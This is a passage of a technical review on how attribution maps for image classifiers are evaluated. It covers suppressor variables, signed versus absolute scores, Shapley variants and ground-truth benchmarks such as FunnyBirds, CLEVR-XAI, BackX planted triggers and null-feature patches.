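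1. It fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around the picture, for example with LIME.
2. It takes real training pictures, gives those close to the picture more weight, and computes the covariance between their inputs and the output of the linear model.

The second step uses the linear model's output instead of the true label, because a map computed from the label would explain the task rather than the network.

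Their small example has three inputs, *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d* and *x*₃ = *d*, and the class is the sign of *s*₁*s*₂. The best classifier computes (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃). If *s*₁ = 1, *s*₂ = 2 and *d* = 3, the inputs are 4, −1 and 3, and the gradient is (2, 1, −1). The suppressor *x*₃ looks like opposing evidence. However, the linear model with these weights computes

2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ = 2*s*₁ + *s*₂

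so *d* has cancelled. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ have a variance of 1, the covariances are 2, 1 and 0, and the suppressor gets nothing.

Gjølbye and colleagues say that this works for any weighting that treats all directions alike, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood, the data spread about equally in every direction, so the covariances are proportional to the original weights (2, 1, −1). PatternLocal therefore seems to need a neighbourhood large enough to show how the inputs vary together, even though the linear model is most accurate in a small one.

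PatternLocal was compared with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and several other methods on the XAI-TRIS images. It clearly did best on the XOR task, and it also did best with moving shapes on white noise. With moving shapes on correlated noise, it beat the other attribution methods but was no better than edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Edge detectors have an advantage here because the shapes have straight, sharp sides. In the examples shown from a second test, with artificial lesions in brain scans, the edge detectors failed and PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's.

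These results support the claim that PatternLocal gives irrelevant pixels smaller scores. They don't show whether the signs of those scores are correct, because both measures use absolute values. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method against the correct answer on separate images, which is fair for a comparison but impossible when the correct answer is unknown. PatternLocal needs training images in which the same position shows roughly the same thing, so it suits brain scans better than everyday photographs.

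### The watermark study

The benchmark images are artificial. In 2026, Clark and colleagues asked whether maps of ordinary photographs distinguish informative from uninformative input. They started from a well-known case in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in images given to a classifier of horses and cars. The watermark was more common in one class, so many people took the map as proof that LRP can reveal what a network has learned.

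Clark and colleagues used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained 25 networks in each of three settings. The first two settings used the uneven and even watermarks described earlier, and the third had no watermarks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a network ranked a random dog above a random cat.

| Training pictures | Tested with uneven watermarks | Tested with even watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
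|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven watermarks | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Even watermarks | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

They then made maps of every test picture with and without the watermark. For each map, they divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average score in the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, in all three settings. The next table shows the percentage of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains (R²).

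| Method | Watermark present or absent | Uneven or even training | Any of the three trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 45 | 2 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP, basic rule | 67 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54 | 3 | 15 |

The presence of the watermark explains at least 45% of the variation, and its link to the class explains at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is in the picture and depend little on the model.

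Their first conclusion is convincing about the maps. A bright watermark in one of these maps is very weak evidence that the network has learned a shortcut, because the watermark is nearly as bright when it is useless. But what they conclude about the model goes too far, for two reasons.

All the maps in the study show absolute values, which hide whether a contribution is positive or negative. Suppose a network trained on images where watermarks are equally common in every class subtracts the watermark from the fur, with contributions of 5 and −4. These sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 9. A network that treats the watermark as evidence for a dog could also have an absolute total of 9, with every contribution positive. Signed maps might have distinguished these networks, but the study didn't include any.

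The other reason is that the watermark affected the output even of networks trained without watermarks. Their accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.1% when half of the pictures in each class had one (bottom row of the accuracy table), so a high score for the watermark was correct. Accuracy fell further, to 84.7%, when most of the watermarked pictures showed dogs, which suggests that on average the watermark pushed these networks towards "cat". It was therefore opposing evidence for "dog", which an unsigned map can't show. The watermark also scored highest in these networks' maps. When these networks are included, the training setting explains 8% to 31% of the variation, so the maps do depend on the model to some extent.

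In a follow-up experiment that helps explain what "conspicuous" means here, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks. The watermark now lowered the score of its area for Gradient SHAP and the basic LRP rule, and for integrated gradients in two of the three settings. DeconvNet and the alpha-beta rule still gave the area a higher score. Where scores fell, the reference input seems to be at least partly responsible, because reversing the encoding turns the usual reference of zero from black into white, which is close to the colour of a bright watermark.

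### Must an important input be informative?

Behind these studies is a disagreement about what a map is for. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) requires that any input a method marks as important must have a statistical relationship with the class. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property:

*x*_j is important ⇒ *x*_j and *y* are not independent

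The test requires every input with a nonzero score to be informative, but an informative input may still get a score of zero. In the fur example, gradient times input fails the test because it gives the uninformative wall a nonzero score, while the pattern passes.

Haufe and colleagues argue that people already read maps as if they had this property. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for that. A doctor who sees a high score for age might reject the model, or start looking for a link between age and the disease. If sex gets a high score in a hiring model, the model may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another input.

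Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, define a faithful map as one that reflects what the model actually does. By that standard, the wall should get its −4. A score of zero would hide that repainting the wall could change the classification.

The association property also conflicts with the benchmark's XOR task if one applies it to each pixel separately. Each shape is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class, even though the shapes together determine it completely. The property would therefore make every pixel unimportant, while the benchmark counts the shapes as the correct answer.

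In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values and argue that the right choice between them depends on the purpose. Shapley values average an input's effect over different sets of known inputs. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. It gives zero to any input the model ignores, but it may evaluate the model on impossible combinations, such as a bright wall in a dark room. The observational version fills in the unknown inputs with values that are likely given the known ones, so it can give credit to an ignored input that is correlated with a used one. For a model that predicted deaths without using body mass index, this version still gave the index a score.

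Each version did better in one of their two experiments. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the interventional ranking. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice in the same terms, as being true to the model or true to the data.

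Being true to the data in this sense does not solve the suppressor problem, though. For the dog with a fur value of 5 and a wall value of 4, if the light follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, the best estimate of *s* from the fur alone is 0.30. Adding the wall raises the estimate to 1, while the wall alone leaves it at 0. The wall's observational Shapley value is the average of its two effects, (0 + 0.70)/2 = 0.35, so the wall now counts as supporting evidence instead of opposing evidence, although it is still uninformative.

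### Causal context

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace this to the way observational Shapley values treat the other inputs. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Suppose the reading is 125. Breakfast explains the whole reading if the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrates, but diabetes is the likely explanation if the patient ate nothing. Given this reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and its Shapley value is negative. A careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

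Glucose is what causal researchers call a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Observing a collider creates a statistical link between its causes, even if they are otherwise independent. Martin and Haufe avoid this by treating the other inputs as if someone had set them by hand, written do(*S*):

importance of *x*_j = E[*y* | *x*_j, do(*S*)] − E[*y* | do(*S*)]

They average this over all sets *S* of other inputs, as for ordinary Shapley values. A glucose level that someone set artificially is no evidence of diabetes, so breakfast has no such evidence to explain away and gets zero importance. The correction for breakfast now counts towards the importance of glucose instead.

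If we treat the wall value as a direct cause of the fur value, as breakfast is of glucose, the methods give the following scores for the same picture:

| Method | Fur | Wall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley, gradient times input | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Observational Shapley | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |

The last row shows a cost of the causal version, which is that its scores no longer have to add up to the prediction.

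Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley gives an input zero if the causal diagram has no open path between it and the class. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the association property, which is useful when inputs affect the class only in combination. For example, if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 1 or −1 at random and *y* = *x*₁*x*₂, neither input is associated with *y* by itself, but both cause it, and cc-Shapley gives credit to both.

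For pictures, the method so far clarifies ideas more than it serves as a practical tool. It requires a known causal diagram without hidden common causes, but in a real photograph the light affects how both the fur and the wall look. The number of sets *S* doubles with each additional input. Pixels also have no fixed meaning, since the same pixel can show fur in one picture and wall in the next. The formula contains the true class *y* rather than the output of a particular network, so it can't show what that network uses.

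The choice of criterion should therefore depend on what the map is for. A map should include suppressors if it is used to predict how a change will affect the network's output or to find inputs that the network doesn't need, but it should leave them out if it is used to learn about the disease or the animal. An association is not enough for someone who wants to change the real outcome, for example by treating a patient, because a symptom can be associated with a disease without causing it.

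Finding shortcuts requires checking both whether the network uses the watermark and whether the watermark is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues note that combining a model with a separate statistical test for each input can distinguish all four combinations of used or ignored and informative or uninformative. For a watermark, one can simply add it to pictures to see whether the logit changes, and count how often it appears in each class. If it changes the logit but is equally common in both classes, the network may be using it to correct for its effect on the picture, and training the network to ignore it could reduce accuracy.

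## Testing a map against known contributions

Adding a watermark to pictures can show that a network uses it, but not whether an attribution map shows that use correctly. Checking the map requires ground truth, the known contribution of each part of the picture. Nobody has this for an ordinary network and photograph, so researchers design the data or the model so that the contributions are known.

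The ground truth can concern how the data were made or what the model computes. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the two explicitly and choose the second. They can easily come apart. Suppose someone generates pictures in which an animal is a dog if it has a snout, but every dog also happens to wear a collar, and the network learns

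dog logit = 0 × snout + 4 × collar

A correct map of this network gives 4 to the collar and 0 to the snout. A test that uses the rule for making the pictures as its answer key would give this map a score of zero and give full marks to a map that wrongly highlights the snout.

A method can also fail a test even though it works as intended. PatternAttribution deliberately leaves out suppressors, so it fails a test that compares its maps with each input's effect on the logit.

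### When the data stand in for the model

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses six classes of shape, filled or empty circles, squares and triangles, drawn on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The colour, size, position and rotation of the shapes were random. All classes had the same mix of backgrounds, and the test pictures used backgrounds that the networks had not seen in training. The correct map is the area of the shape.

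This is a fact about the data. Domeniconi and colleagues extend it to the model by pointing out that their four networks were right on about 99% of test pictures, and conclude that the networks must rely on the shape. That conclusion is convincing, but it doesn't justify counting any score on the background as an error, as they also do. An uninformative background can still affect the logit, as the wall did in the fur example. Also, an empty circle differs from a filled one in what shows through the middle, so a network probably has to use the background there. If the correct map covers only the drawn outline, it leaves out those pixels.

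The dataset's main purpose was to judge other tests by how well they agreed with the similarity between a map and the shape. Any error in the assumed answer therefore carries over to the ranking of those tests.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* makes the same kind of substitution in a task where a network answers questions about a picture. Each of its 10,000 pictures shows 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. A typical simple question asks what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and the correct map is the area of that sphere. The short program that generated the question lists the objects the question refers to. Complex questions, such as how many objects have the same size as the brown sphere, have no single correct list, so the benchmark supplies several, from the sphere alone to every object that any step of the program returned.

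Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) object in *Do Explanations Explain?* that a network is not guaranteed to use the intended features of such pictures. More specifically, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that a network could use a sphere's shadow, which falls outside the sphere. The first objection also applies to the XAI-TRIS benchmark, which likewise takes its answer from the way the images were made.

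CLEVR-XAI does not test opposing evidence. Before scoring a map, it combines the map's three colour values at each pixel into one non-negative number. It tries ten ways of doing this and reports the best result for each method. It also leaves out pictures whose Grad-CAM map is zero everywhere. Because Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, all the evidence in those maps was probably negative, so the benchmark probably excludes the cases where losing the sign matters most.

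### Scoring four maps

Even when the true contributions are known, the wrong measure can fail to distinguish supporting, opposing and ignored input. Suppose a model's true contributions add up to 6 in a supporting region, −2 in an opposing region and 0 in a region it ignores. One method recovers these numbers exactly. A second takes absolute values, a third sets negative values to zero, and a fourth is an edge detector that does not use the model at all.

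CLEVR-XAI's main measure is the share of a map's total that lies in the correct region. In this example, it is the share of positive score that lies in the supporting region. The table adds a measure for each of the other two factors. The sign score is 1 if the opposing region has a negative total and 0 otherwise.

| Map | Supporting, opposing, ignored | Positive score in supporting region | Sign score, opposing region | Absolute score on ignored input |
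|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, −2, 0 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| Absolute values | 6, 2, 0 | 75% | 0 | 0% |
| Negatives cut off | 6, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Edge detector | 2, 2, 4 | 25% | 0 | 50% |

The correct map and the one that lost the opposing evidence both score 100% on the common measure, and only the sign score distinguishes them. The last column separates the edge detector from the other three maps, which score equally well there.

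Taking absolute values before scoring makes matters worse. The correct map becomes (6, 2, 0) and its score drops to 75%, while the less accurate map without negatives keeps its 100%. Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1, as Domeniconi and colleagues do, causes a different problem. If the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the correct map becomes (1, 0, 0.25), which makes the ignored region look like weak support.

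A map that is negative everywhere would pass the sign score, so the supporting region needs its own sign score. The absolute share should use individual pixels rather than regional totals, because scores of 3 and −3 inside an ignored region would cancel in the total.

### Five ways to know what a model computes

The measures are only as good as the contributions they compare a map with. The table shows which of the three factors can be checked with each source of ground truth about the model.

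| Source of ground truth | Supporting evidence | Opposing evidence | Ignored input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model that adds up patch scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, for whole patches |
| Removing parts of synthetic pictures | Yes | Yes, if the score keeps the sign | Yes, for that removal |
| Planted trigger | Yes, for the planted class | Possibly, for the original class | Only in comparison with the clean picture |
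| Patch built to have no effect | Only with a second patch | No | Yes, for that patch |

The simplest option is to set the weights by hand, as in the three-input dog classifier, where the contributions are known to be 6, −2 and 0. A small trained network can also work if someone can read its weights, as with the green-pixel network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues mention earlier work that replaced the trained model with a set of written rules. This gives full control, but rules have no gradients, so they can only test methods that use just inputs and outputs. Other tests modify the data and retrain a model so that the correct answer is known, but *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that these cover only the kinds of ground truth that someone can induce. A method that does well on a model with three inputs may still fail on one with millions of weights.

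A model that adds up patch scores is closer to an ordinary classifier. BagNet, for example, applies a linear classifier to the features of each small patch and combines the results into the logit. Each patch's score is its exact signed contribution, and a patch with a score of zero adds nothing. The computation within each patch is as hard to trace as in any other deep network.

### Removing parts from synthetic birds

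In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) get their ground truth by intervention. They designed 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A computer draws the birds, so it can redraw any of them without its beak. The beak's contribution is the resulting fall in the logit. Occlusion measures contribution in the same way, but redrawing fills the gap better because the new picture shows whatever was behind the beak. To make such pictures familiar to the classifier, they removed random parts from half of the training pictures and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct.

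One of their tests ranks the bird's five parts by their total score in the map and by how much the logit falls when each is removed, then measures the correlation between the two rankings. They rescale the result so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is no correlation. In principle this covers opposing evidence, because a part whose removal raises the logit should rank last. But the test uses maps for the bird's true species, and all five parts belong to that species, so opposing parts are probably rare.

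The other test that bears on signs compares the maps for two wrong species, A and B, on the same bird. Each species shares two parts with the bird, and the two pairs do not overlap. The parts shared with A should score higher in the map for A than in the map for B, and the reverse should hold for the parts shared with B. Suppose the parts shared with A contribute 3 to A's logit and −4 to B's. A signed map passes because 3 is greater than −4, but taking absolute values makes it fail because 3 is less than 4.

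The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation. Higher is better in both tests.

| Network | Wrong species, signed | Wrong species, absolute | Ranking of parts, signed | Ranking of parts, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Taking absolute values lowered the score for wrong species by 0.08 to 0.17. Retraining a network changed this score by at most 0.04 for signed integrated gradients, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that negative values help to identify regions that do not belong to a class. The drop is good evidence that the sign carries information about the class, but it doesn't show that the negative scores are correct. A map with its negative scores set to zero would also pass the test in the example, since 3 is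 more than 0.

Another rule in the benchmark groups opposing input with ignored input. Hesse and colleagues call a part or a background object unimportant if removing it lowers the target logit by less than 5%. A rock whose removal raises the logit from 10 to 12 therefore counts as unimportant, just like one whose removal changes nothing. Their ResNet-50 got a perfect score for ignoring the background by this rule, but background objects could still have lowered the species' logit.

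BagNet had the best overall result, at 0.90, but scored only 0.76 for ranking parts, which is a correlation of 0.52. This is surprisingly low for a model whose map shows exactly how the logit adds up. One likely reason is that a patch's contribution differs from the effect of removing the object part in it. If a patch with a beak adds 5 to the logit and the same patch without the beak adds 3, the patch contributes 5, but removing the beak lowers the logit by only 2. Both values are exact, but the contribution is measured against zero and the effect of removal is measured against the background behind the beak.

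### Silhouettes and a very small step

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the FunnyBirds into white silhouettes on black. Species that had differed only in colour became identical, which left 47. They trained a ResNet-50 on the silhouettes and computed each part's contribution by removing it, as before. The model's F1 score, a measure of overall accuracy, was only 0.89, but they argue that this doesn't matter because the ground truth comes from the model itself and holds even where the model is wrong. This is an advantage over the shapes on busy backgrounds, where the argument depends on high accuracy.

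The table shows two of their measures. Similarity is the sum, over all pixels, of the smaller of the map's value and the true value, and it equals 1 for a perfect match. The area under the curve measures how well the map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Similarity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
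| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME has the lowest similarity but ranks first on the other measure. LIME and KernelSHAP first cut the picture into regions of similar pixels, which is easy with a white bird on black, so they give the background little or no score. Their low similarity suggests that they find the bird but do not divide the credit correctly among its parts. The differences in similarity are small compared with the variation between pictures (a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the three best methods), so the order of the methods on this measure means little.

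The similarity measure can't test opposing evidence, however the negative numbers are handled, because it compares two sets of shares and shares cannot be negative. In the example with four maps, setting negative values to zero first gives both the correct map and the map without negatives a similarity of 1. Taking absolute values first gives both the correct map and the absolute map a similarity of 1. Putting the raw numbers into the formula gives 6 − 2 + 0 = 4 for all three of these maps.

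The same study contains a test on tables of numbers that shows how much depends on the size of the intervention. A small network learned whether

0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2)

is above 0.6, for inputs between 0 and 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined each input's true contribution as the change in the output when that input falls by one step of 0.01. The plain gradient reached a similarity of 0.98, while the other five methods reached between 0.56 and 0.78. This was to be expected, since the effect of a tiny step is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients answers a different question, about the change from zero. If *x*₁ is 1, it adds 0.5 to the sum, but lowering it by one step changes the sum by less than 0.0001. A method that gives *x*₁ a high score is right about the first number and wrong about the second.

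All three terms also rise with their inputs, so every input supports the same answer. The gradient maps in this study used absolute values, which remove the difference in sign between supporting and opposing input. Because the test had no opposing input, this loss could not lower their scores.

### Planted triggers

Yang and colleagues (not the group behind LPR) add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some of the training pictures and change the labels of those pictures to one chosen class. The network learns to assign that class to pictures with the trigger, in some settings every time. Any difference between the network's outputs for the same picture with and without the trigger must come from the pixels that the trigger changed.

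The BackX benchmark tests whether an attribution method can find the trigger that makes a network predict a planted class. The method explains the planted class, and the highest-scored pixels are replaced with those from the clean picture. If the map has found the trigger, the network should return to its original answer. BackX measures how often the attack still succeeds, how much of the trigger the map found, and how far the logits of the planted and original classes return to their clean values. Because the replacement pixels come from the clean picture, this avoids most of the problems with artificial fillings.

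Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and ImageNet. Methods that use gradients, or integrate them between two images, generally did better than class activation maps. More visible triggers were not easier to find. This is a little surprising because maps in the watermark study seemed to respond mostly to how conspicuous a watermark was. In BackX, however, the network also had to learn each trigger anew, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it needs to adjust its weights less to learn an obvious trigger.

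All three gradient methods did better with absolute scores than with signed ones on all three datasets. Grad-CAM without its final ReLU hardly changed. For the integrated methods, absolute values helped less as the pictures got darker.

An example with one pixel can explain this pattern. Suppose the pixel's clean value is 5, the trigger lowers it to 3, and the slope of the planted class's logit is −3 throughout.

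| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of the trigger | (3 − 5) × −3 | 6 |
| Gradient | −3 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | (3 − 0) × −3 | −9 |
| Integrated gradients, clean reference | (3 − 5) × −3 | 6 |

The trigger supports the planted class, but a signed gradient ranks this pixel near the bottom because brightening it would lower the logit. Taking the absolute value moves it up. Integrated gradients with a black reference also gets the sign wrong, because the ground truth compares the pixel with the clean picture. When the clean picture is dark, the two references nearly agree and the signs are more reliable. The advantage of absolute values in BackX therefore mostly reflects this mismatch between references and doesn't show that signs are useless.

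A planted trigger provides ground truth about supporting evidence, but the correct attribution for the rest of the image is less clear. Other pixels may also affect the logit of the planted class, and a map with a black reference would be right to show that. But when BackX replaces exactly as many pixels as the trigger covers, every pixel ranked above the trigger lowers the map's BackX score.

BackX does not test opposing evidence, although it comes close. The trigger often has to lower the original class's logit as well as raise the planted class's, and Yang and colleagues measure how far the original logit recovers. They could also have computed a map for the original class and checked whether the trigger's total attribution in it is negative. This would be a fair test for every picture in which adding the trigger lowers the original logit. Running the model with and without the trigger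 identifies these pictures.

### Patches built to have no effect

Khakzar and colleagues leave the network alone and build the input around it. They start with a picture of random noise and adjust a patch until it strongly activates a class A. Then they adjust another patch, which has to activate class B without affecting the output for A. The second patch minimises

(loss that favours B) + (*A* with both patches − *A* with the first patch only)² + (*A* with the second patch only − *A* with noise only)²

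where *A* is the output for class A. If the two squared terms reach zero, adding the second patch changes nothing for class A, whether or not the first patch is there. Khakzar and colleagues call it a null feature. The test is the share of the map for A that falls on this patch, and the correct share is zero.

This test of ignored input is especially useful because the patch is strong evidence for another class. DMBP's complementary metric and the overlap test for BiCAM rely on the assumption that evidence for a cat is evidence against a dog. This test separates the two by construction, so a map that gives the patch a large negative score for class A is wrong. The test can reveal false opposing evidence in a map, but it cannot check whether a map detects real opposing evidence, because it contains none.

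Yang and colleagues object that little is known about how such optimised patches relate to the correct attributions. This seems too harsh for the patch as a whole, since four runs of the network show directly whether adding it changes the output. The objection has more force for methods that use inputs between the noise and the patch. Suppose *a* and *n* show how much of each patch is present, from 0 to 1, and the output is

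*f* = *a* + *an*(1 − *n*)

Adding the whole second patch does not change the output, because *n*(1 − *n*) is zero at both *n* = 0 and *n* = 1. Adding only part of it does, so integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) assigns −1/6 to the second patch and 7/6 to the first. These values are correct under the method's own definition. Similarly, pixels inside a null patch may have contributions of 3 and −3 that cancel, so a signed total is a fairer test than a total of absolute values.

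Khakzar and colleagues also build two patches that each suffice to produce the full output for a class. Occlusion gives both zero, as in the earlier example of the maximum. They expect a good map to give both patches equal credit. But *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that some models have more than one correct explanation, and that methods based on Shapley values target a different one from methods that search for the smallest sufficient set of inputs. A Shapley method would share the credit equally here. A method that searches for the smallest sufficient set could correctly select just one patch, and would score worse on this test for doing so.

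### Logic gates and three readings of a negative score

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested attribution methods on 21 small datasets made from logic gates. The inputs are short lists of numbers rather than pictures. In the simplest datasets, each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Some inputs feed gates such as AND, OR and "exactly one is true", and a final gate combines the results into the class. Other inputs feed no gate and serve as a comparison. This ground truth describes the data rather than the network, but the datasets are small enough to check a network on every possible input. The main results use only networks that classified every input correctly.

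Schwenke and Atzmueller's main measure records an error if any input necessary for the answer scores below the highest-scored irrelevant input. Because there is no agreement on what a negative score means, they tried three readings of each map: leaving the scores as they were, setting negative scores to zero, and taking absolute values. For eight of the fourteen methods, the table shows the reading with the fewest errors and how often errors still occurred, averaged over the classes.

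| Method | Best reading of negative scores | Cases with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Absolute value | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Absolute value | 28% |
| DeconvNet | Absolute value | 32% |
| DeepLIFT | Set to zero | 32% |
| KernelSHAP | Set to zero | 45% |
| LRP | Set to zero | 46% |
| Grad-CAM | Left as it is | 46% |
| SHAP-IQ | Left as it is | 52% |

Even the best method ranked an irrelevant input above a needed one in about a quarter of cases, on problems the networks had solved perfectly. No single way of reading the scores suited every method. KernelSHAP and SHAP-IQ, which both approximate Shapley values, did best with different readings. A negative score therefore may not mean the same thing in every method.

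The choice of reading is weaker evidence of what the negative scores mean than it may seem. If a needed input scores −3 and the highest irrelevant one scores −1, setting both to zero turns an error into a tie, which isn't an error under the definition. Taking absolute values ranks any input with a large score highly, whether the score is positive or negative.

The measure leaves out opposing evidence that another input overrides, such as the 1 in an AND gate with the inputs 1 and −1. The −1 alone makes the gate's output false. If the score is the probability of "false" and unknown inputs are true half of the time, the score is 0.75 when neither input is known, 0.5 when only the 1 is known, and 1 once the −1 is known. The Shapley values for "false" are then 0.375 for the −1 and −0.125 for the 1, so the 1 counts as opposing evidence.

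| Reading | The input −1 | The input 1 | Irrelevant input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |

All three readings pass, because only the −1 is needed and it always scores highest. The measure doesn't include the opposing input, so it can't show which reading of that input is correct.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also warn that a network with perfect accuracy may still change its output slightly when an irrelevant input changes. A small score on such an input can therefore be correct about the network even though the input doesn't affect the result of the logic. With datasets this small, one could measure the effect by flipping each input and recording how the logit changes. These measurements would replace the truth table with ground truth about the network and give every input a sign.

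## Removing pixels from a trained classifier's input

When the true contributions are unknown, the usual test is to remove some pixels, run the network again and see how the explained score changes. If a map has the right signs, each of the three factors leads to a different prediction:

- Removing a supporting region lowers the score.
- Removing an opposing region raises the score.
- Removing an ignored region, or varying it in any other way, leaves the score unchanged.

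The first two predictions depend on the reference, so the filling should match the map's reference input. The third should hold for every filling, so a single unchanged score is weak evidence for it. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) show another difficulty using the function *f* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)². If both inputs are 1, integrated gradients with a reference of zero assigns each an attribution of zero. Removing both leaves the output at 0, as it would for ignored input, but removing either one alone raises it to 1. Checking regions that score near zero therefore requires removing them one at a time as well as together.

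### Why a ranking can't locate zero

The most common removal tests, deletion and insertion, use only the order of the scores. The three-input dog classifier from the beginning, where the snout contributes 6, the whiskers −2 and the sky 0, shows what these tests miss. When the inputs are removed from highest to lowest score, removing the snout lowers the logit from 4 to −2, removing the sky leaves it at −2, and removing the whiskers raises it to 0. The table compares the correct map with two copies with a constant added to every score. The last column counts how many of the three removal predictions are correct.

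| Map | Snout | Whiskers | Sky | Area under deletion curve | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | −2 | 0 | −0.67 | 3 |
| Correct plus 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Correct minus 1 | 5 | −3 | −1 | −0.67 | 2 |

In the second map, all three inputs look like supporting evidence. In the third, the ignored sky looks like opposing evidence. The inputs are in the same order in all three maps (snout, sky, whiskers), so the deletion test gives each map the same result.

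*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion. It can treat this task as learning an order because both metrics depend only on the order of a map's values. Such training does not determine where zero falls in that order.

Removing the lowest-scored pixels first also fails to test the map's sign. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses this order and measures the area under the curve of the target's probability. In the example, the logit rises from 4 to 6 and stays there until the snout is removed. The rise shows that the lowest-ranked input, the whiskers, opposed the class, but it is the same whether the map gave them −2 or 1.

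Even a test that uses the scores themselves can miss a constant shift in them. One of the measures in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) removes 100 random sets of 7,526 input numbers each and correlates the total score of each set with the resulting drop in the prediction. Because the sets are the same size, adding a constant to every score changes all 100 totals by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged.

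Some measures do depend on where zero lies, such as the share of positive score that falls inside an annotated box (*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, 2026). If the box contains only the snout, this share is 100% for the correct map and 69% after adding 3. However, the box marks where a person found the evidence, so the measure doesn't check zero against the network.

Researchers also differ in how they order the pixels in signed maps. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) sorts by absolute score or by signed score, depending on the method. Sorting the correct map by absolute score would remove the whiskers second, which raises the logit early and worsens the area from −0.67 to 0. The correct map would then score worse than one that set the opposing evidence to zero.

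To test the signs, one has to divide the map at zero and remove the negatively scored regions separately.

### Removing negative evidence in 2020

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, ran such a test on a map that compares the class probability with and without each patch of 8 by 8 pixels:

score = log₂ (probability with the patch / probability without it)

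If removing a patch raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the patch gets a score of −0.26. As in prediction difference analysis, the probability without the patch is an average over several plausible fillings. A separate neural network generates these fillings from the surrounding pixels.

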